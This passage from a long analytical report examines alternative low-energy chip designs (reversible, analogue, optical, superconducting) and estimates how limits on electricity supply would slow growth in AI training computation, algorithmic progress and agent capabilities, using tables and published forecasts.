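Buying those extra chips would cost much more than the electricity they saved. Ho and colleagues give a 2023 price of $30,000 for an H100 and about $3,000 for five years of its electricity. If ten reversible chips at the same price each ran at a tenth of an H100's speed and together used a tenth of its energy, they would save $2,700 in electricity but add $270,000 in hardware. Reversible chips would have to be far cheaper, or lose little speed, to make sense for anyone who can buy more power.

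The London company Vaire tested the most advanced chip of this kind, Ice River, in August 2025. It used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank of Vaire says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy. A 30% saving means about 43% more computation per joule, roughly what conventional AI chips gain in a year. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe, in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*, that the logic was deliberately simple, consisting of shift registers and adders.

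About a dozen earlier reversible-logic programmes made working test chips, but none led to a commercial product. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) blames losses in the inductors, the coils that store the recovered energy between cycles. He proposes superconducting inductors, which can store more energy in a small area. One layer would be enough for a small chip that controls quantum bits, but a chip like Nvidia's B200, which uses around a kilowatt, would need hundreds of layers.

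Reversible computers also need extra memory or extra steps, since they must keep intermediate results until they can undo them. In *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) calculate the best compromise for a computation with steps in a linear sequence. With room for *S* saved states, a computer can complete at most 2^(S−1) steps without erasing anything. Each extra saved state doubles this maximum but nearly triples the number of operations.

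Their solution is to run a block of steps reversibly, erase one saved state and repeat. In one example, the computer can hold four saved states, and an erasure uses eight times as much energy as a reversible operation. Advancing four steps then takes nine reversible operations and one erasure, which together use as much energy as 17 reversible operations. Erasing the old state after every step would use as much as 36. If an erasure uses no more energy than a reversible operation, erasing after every step uses the least energy and reversibility saves nothing.

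### Analogue and optical computing

Analogue computing in memory would avoid fetching weights by multiplying matrices where the weights are stored. Each memory cell stores a weight as its electrical conductance, and each input arrives as a voltage. The current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire. Neural networks also tolerate small errors, so *Predictive first-principles simulations* predicts that inference hardware could use less than 100 kT per switch.

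Where thermal noise limits an analogue chip's precision, each extra bit takes four times the energy, so going from 4 to 8 bits takes 256 times as much. The same increase takes only about four times as much energy in a digital multiplier. Analogue chips must also convert their results to digital form, which can use up much of the energy they save.

Large data centres have less to gain than small devices because, in the H100 calculation above, fetching weights used only 15% of the energy per token with 1,000 users in a batch. A trillion-weight model would also need at least a trillion memory cells, and training would have to rewrite them at every step.

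Optical circuits carry numbers as light, which takes little extra energy to send over longer distances because it does not charge a wire. Light beams can also perform matrix multiplication by interfering with each other as they pass through a circuit. But light is hard to store, and one beam barely affects another in ordinary materials. Electronics must usually handle memory and the non-linear steps between multiplications, so the system loses energy converting signals between light and electricity.

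Size is another obstacle. The infrared light commonly used in these circuits has a wavelength of about 1,500 nanometres, about 30 times the spacing of transistors on recent chips. An optical component one wavelength wide would take up about 1,000 times the area of a transistor. Light is therefore better suited to connecting chips than to doing their arithmetic.

### Superconducting circuits

Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance and can switch with very little energy. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, October 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that flips with an estimated five times the minimum energy. It works at about 4 kelvin (−269°C), where Landauer's minimum is about 1/70 of its value at room temperature.

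Cooling reduces the energy advantage of chips that run at 4 kelvin. Even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules of electricity to remove one joule of heat at that temperature, and real ones need several times more. If the refrigerator used 500 joules per joule removed, an illustrative figure, a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips before cooling would shrink to 2,000-fold.

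That would still be a very large gain, but it applies to a single memory bit. An AI chip would need billions of superconducting components working together, and these are typically much larger than transistors. It would also need either a large memory at 4 kelvin or fast links to memory at room temperature, and every cable from outside would carry heat into the refrigerator.

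## What power limits do to the pace of AI progress

AI progress depends on algorithms as well as computation, so a power shortage slows progress less than it slows the growth of computation. If power for training grew 1.5-fold a year instead of the 3.2-fold needed to sustain recent growth in computation, progress would probably be a quarter to a half slower. The size of the slowdown depends mainly on how much computation researchers need to find better algorithms.

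### Growth in training computation

If PUE and utilisation stay the same, the yearly growth factor for computation is the product of the growth factors for power, FLOP per joule and run length.

Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. Suppose that frontier runs stay at around 100 days and that chips keep doing 40% more computation per joule each year. For computation to grow 4.5-fold a year, power must then grow by 4.5 ÷ 1.4, or 3.2-fold. If power grows only 1.5-fold a year, computation grows by 1.5 × 1.4, or 2.1-fold. After four years, the largest run would be 410 times its starting size at the faster rate and 19 times at the slower rate.

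Current plans are close to the 1.5-fold scenario. Epoch AI's projections for the largest sites imply that the record for IT power will grow about 1.7-fold a year until May 2028.

Developers can partly offset the power limit. Making training runs 15% longer each year would raise annual growth in the limited case from 2.1-fold to 2.4-fold. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training could almost double computation once, offsetting about 11 months of the difference between the two cases. However, chip efficiency may not keep growing at 40% a year, because designers will probably find gains harder during the 2030s as they approach physical limits.

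### Adding algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed falls to a sixth, the developer's chips can do what previously took six times as many. The growth in effective computation is therefore the growth in computation multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast algorithms improve. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then described each model by:

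**capability = k × ln(training computation) + b**

Here *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Meta trained each of three families of Llama models with a single recipe, so comparing models of different sizes within each family gives an estimate of *k*, which averaged 0.168. At the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

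The table combines this sixfold gain with several rates of power growth. Capability in this model rises with the logarithm of computation, so the last column gives a ratio of logarithms. For the limited case, ln 12.6 ÷ ln 27 is 0.77, so progress is 23% slower.

| Yearly growth in power | Basis | Growth in computation | Growth in effective computation | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2× | needed for 4.5-fold growth | 4.5× | 27× | none |
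| 2.3× | record for one site since mid-2024 | 3.2× | 19× | 10% |
| 1.5× | limited case | 2.1× | 12.6× | 23% |
| 1.25× | IEA projection for all AI-focused data centres | 1.75× | 10.5× | 29% |
| 1× | no new power | 1.4× | 8.4× | 35% |

In the limited case, an improvement that would have taken a year takes about 16 months. Even with no new power, effective computation would grow 8.4-fold a year if owners kept replacing old chips with new ones.

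These percentages depend on an uncertain estimate of algorithmic progress. Across the three Llama families, Ho and colleagues found yearly gains from 1-fold, meaning no gain, to 50-fold. The limited case would be 51% slower than the baseline if algorithms did not improve, but only 14% slower if they improved 50-fold a year. The researchers are more suspicious of the high estimates, which come from the Llama 3.1 family.

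New training methods can also change the pace of progress by more than the power-limited case does. In the same data, frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models, and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. The method for detecting accelerations had an average false-positive rate of 38% in simulations, but AI progress on a separate measure sped up by a similar amount in 2024.

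### How much algorithms depend on experiments

The calculation so far assumes that algorithms improve sixfold a year no matter how little computation researchers have. This is doubtful, because researchers find better algorithms partly by training many models and comparing them. A company-wide power shortage would leave less computation for these experiments.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in computation affects algorithmic progress, using an equation that economists apply to research in general. Ideas may get harder to find as algorithms improve, so steady progress requires more and more experiments. In the main version of the model, computation is the only input to research, and the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then proportional to the growth rate of computation for experiments. If computation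 for experiments grows half as fast, so does algorithmic efficiency.

A second version includes research staff. With values estimated for OpenAI, it becomes:

**growth in algorithmic efficiency = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth in experiment computation + 0.67 × growth in staff)**

All the growth rates in this formula are logarithmic. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while computation growth fell from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year, algorithmic progress would slow by about 31%. The table applies each version of the model to the sixfold estimate.

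| Inputs to algorithmic research | Yearly algorithmic gain in the limited case | Growth in effective computation | Slowdown | Time to make one year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by computation | 6× | 12.6× | 23% | 16 months |
| Computation and staff | 3.4× | 7.2× | 40% | 20 months |
| Computation only | 2.4× | 5.1× | 51% | 24 months |

The middle row is the most plausible for a company whose researchers are mostly human. Experiments matter, but researchers can choose better ones or run them at a smaller scale.

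Some algorithms help only in large training runs, so small experiments may not reveal their value. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but fourfold in one of 10²⁵. If runs stopped growing, developers would miss gains of this kind. Davidson thinks the effect on estimates of algorithmic progress is small, because AI companies probably measure that progress every few months, and their computation doesn't grow much in that time. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether algorithmic gains depend on scale.

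AI systems that do research could counteract this slowdown. To make up for all the lost computation in the limited case, algorithms would need to improve about 13-fold a year instead of sixfold, which is 43% faster on a logarithmic scale. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says progress may speed up as AI takes on more algorithmic research, even if training runs do not grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

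Outsiders cannot yet check how large this effect is. The evaluation group METR had unusually deep access when it examined the effect for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030

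In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several limits would allow by 2030. For comparison, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several American sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
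| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the cluster | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last limit exists because a model must process each batch before it starts the next, and signals take time to pass through its layers. Larger batches help only up to a point.

Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips. The power estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 H100s using 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected hardware to become four times as efficient, 8-bit training to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

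Epoch's forecast for single sites has held up well so far. With cooling, Fairwater Wisconsin will need about 2.7 GW in 2028, near the middle of Epoch's range for one campus. Efficiency has improved faster than Epoch expected. Moving from 16-bit arithmetic on H100s to 8-bit arithmetic on Rubin chips already gives the eightfold gain it expected by 2030. However, training runs have not become much longer.

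If Microsoft filled Fairwater with Rubin chips that delivered the same computation per watt as Epoch projects for Narvik, the site could do about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. That total would fall within the forecast range two years early, although a single run might not use the site's full capacity.

The largest documented training run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. To reach Epoch's central figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, the largest run would have to grow 3.3-fold a year. At the limited case's 2.1-fold a year, it would reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of Epoch's figure but still 1,000 times GPT-4.

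### Frontier models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

Developers have recently advanced the frontier with training runs far smaller than their sites could support. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he credits rapid algorithmic progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the FLOP figure includes both reinforcement learning and the earlier training on text.

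Electricity did not force Anthropic to keep these runs so small. Under the assumptions of the 1 GW example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s needs about 50 MW for 100 days, while New Carlisle has over 1,000 MW of IT power. The 30,000 Rubin chips planned for Narvik could complete such a run in less than six days using 8-bit numbers.

Part of the explanation is that developers found cheaper ways to improve models than making them larger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that training models to reason offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost, at least for a time. In Kaplan's data, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan uses the increase to show what reinforcement learning can add.

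This saving may be temporary. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, argued that initial training would become worth scaling again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so it also allows for larger runs. The forum commenter Vladimir Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models probably used more computation, and guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0. A developer can also train a smaller model partly on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model's FLOP count then leaves out some of the computation behind it. Ho and colleagues excluded such models from their estimate for this reason.

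The figure also excludes failed runs and experiments. Anthropic may have needed a lot of computation to find algorithms that let the final runs use little. McCandlish says computation is still an important foundation for AI research. Small final runs are therefore consistent with the view that finding better algorithms depends on experiments, and they are poor evidence that a company could progress as quickly with less power overall.

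### Forecasts of a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues forecast how slower growth in computation would affect AI capabilities. They measure capability by time horizon, which is the length of tasks an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long those tasks take humans. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In their model, halving the growth rate of computation for training and experiments also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

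The fall from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold growth almost exactly halves the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, which would stretch the doubling time for task length from seven months to about fourteen. Going from tasks that take an eight-hour day to tasks that take a 170-hour working month requires 4.4 doublings, which would take 5.1 years instead of 2.6.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans as of September 2025, under which computation grows at close to its earlier rate until about 2028 and then slows.

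| Milestone | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | seven years later than the trend |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If extra computation also brings diminishing returns, as the data weakly suggest, the delays grow. AI would then reach 50% success on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

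The researchers tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In both, time horizon rose at a similar rate with training computation, over about four orders of magnitude. This supports the assumed link between computation and capability, but two families are a small sample. The test also does not show that algorithmic progress depends on experiments.

The forecast also assumes there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve algorithms at an accelerating rate without more chips. It is therefore best read as an estimate of the delay if computation remains the bottleneck in research. Including staff lowers the effect of halving computation growth only slightly, from 50% to about 45%.

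Longer lead times could slow AI scaling even without a shortage of money or power. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI argues that companies will scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold each, and decide after each one whether to continue. Lead times grow with scale. Early developers could rent the chips they needed, later ones had to negotiate for tens of thousands, and the next steps require new data centres and chip factories. Computation grows 4.6-fold a year if a tenfold step takes 18 months, but only 2.2-fold if it takes three years. A long wait for a grid connection can therefore slow scaling as much as a permanent limit on power growth, even if the power eventually arrives.

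Forecasts of rapid progress make much more optimistic assumptions about power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of how AI might develop, puts the leading company's power use at around 10 GW by December 2027. That now looks early, because Epoch AI projects just over 9 GW for OpenAI's whole Stargate programme in 2029, although OpenAI also uses other sites.

Such a forecast could still come true if each advance needed less power. The forecasting group behind *AI 2027* now expects even a severe cut in research computation to have a limited effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies limit work on capabilities to 15% of their computation. They roughly estimate that doing so from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research.

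In one illustration, a hypothetical company spends 64% of its computation on capabilities. Cutting that share to 15% is a 4.3-fold reduction, equal to about one year of growth at the recent rate. A power shortage would take effect more gradually, and a company facing one could protect its research by serving fewer customers.

### Power compared with chips, money and data

Relieving the power shortage would speed up AI progress only until something else limited it. The table shows yearly growth in computation, calculated from earlier figures for the industry using annual gains of 40% in computation per joule and 30% in computation per dollar.

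| Limit | Basis | Growth in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Power | IEA: electricity use triples in five years | 1.25 × 1.4 = 1.75× |
| Chips | EPRI: installed chips grow from 10 GW to 120 GW in five years | 1.64 × 1.4 = 2.3× |
| Money | IEA: five companies' spending rises 75% in 2026 | 1.75 × 1.3 = 2.3× |

The differences are small compared with the uncertainties. The IEA's projection allows for shortages of chips and memory, so it doesn't reflect power limits alone. Spending is also unlikely to rise by 75% every year. The comparison suggests that unlimited power would raise the industry's growth in computation from about 1.75-fold to 2.3-fold, well short of the 4.5-fold trend for the largest runs.

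Those runs grew faster than the industry because developers gave them a larger share of its chips, but the cost alone would keep that share from rising for long. If a cluster began with 1 GW of IT power and grew 3.2-fold a year, it would reach 33 GW in three years and cost about $1.3 trillion at Epoch's general price of $38 billion per gigawatt. If it grew 1.5-fold a year instead, it would reach 3.4 GW and cost $128 billion.

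Data is harder to compare because developers can make more of it. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by half by 2030. Images, video and audio could perhaps triple the supply. At the low end of Epoch's range, data would limit training runs to 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly more than Fairwater could do in 100 days. Developers can also generate training data with models, but this takes computation and therefore power.

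China is a useful test of how much power matters by itself. It added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, almost a third of all American capacity. Even if only 13% of that were firm, the share PJM credits to solar plants, the firm capacity would be 56 GW, nearly twice the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. Yet Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

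The most likely explanation is a shortage of advanced chips. American export controls restrict sales of the best ones to China, and Chinese manufacturers cannot yet make enough good substitutes. One site is an imperfect measure of a country, since Chinese companies may spread their chips more widely. But the comparison is strong evidence that plentiful electricity does not produce large AI sites without advanced chips. It is much less informative about the United States, where companies can buy the chips but have more trouble connecting them to power.

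### Training, research and the number of agents

A company short of power can choose which work to slow down. Final training runs are the easiest to protect because they use less than a sixth of all computation, by the figures for OpenAI and two Chinese developers. Suppose a company's total computation grows 2.1-fold a year but it wants its largest run to keep growing 4.5-fold:

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
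|---|---|---|---|
| Total computation | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Final training run | 0.17 | 0.75 | 3.4 |
| Left for experiments and users | 0.83 | 1.35 | 1.0 |

In the third year, the run would need more computation than the company had. It would have left less computation for experiments and customers well before then, so few companies would reach that point.

The leading developers could also buy capacity from others. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computation probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served cloud customers and uses such as recommending content. If the five acquired all the rest, their computation would more than double, which would make up for about one year of growing 2.1-fold instead of 4.5-fold. A shortage that slows the whole industry may therefore slow frontier developers later and by less.

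A limit on a company's total power would affect research more than final training runs, because experiments use a larger share of computation and a developer needs many of them. Experiments are easy to spread across small sites, so a limit on the size of one site would hardly affect them.

Power most directly limits the number of AI agents a company can run. Halving the power for inference halves the number of agents. Halving the computation in a training run lowers capability by 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.12 units on the scale of Ho and colleagues, about two and a half months of progress at the frontier.

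AI 2027 forecasts that the leading company will use 6% of its computation to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each producing 500 words a second. If the company has 10 GW and power use is proportional to computation, the copies use 600 MW, or about 600 watts each. With 5 GW, the company could run half a million copies on the same 6% share, or keep the full million by taking another 6% from other work.

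More efficient models can quickly increase the number of tasks AI companies can run on a given supply of power. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If it kept falling tenfold a year, companies could run 15 times as many of the same tasks each year with 1.5-fold annual growth in power, or 32 times as many with 3.2-fold growth. In practice, they would use some of the gain for longer and harder tasks.

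If agents come to do most AI research, a power shortage will mean fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments. The staff term in the second version of Whitfill and colleagues' model would then also depend on electricity, and the slowdown in the limited case could be closer to a half than to a quarter. Agents might also find better algorithms fast enough to offset the slowdown, but they would need to raise the yearly algorithmic gain from sixfold to about thirteenfold.
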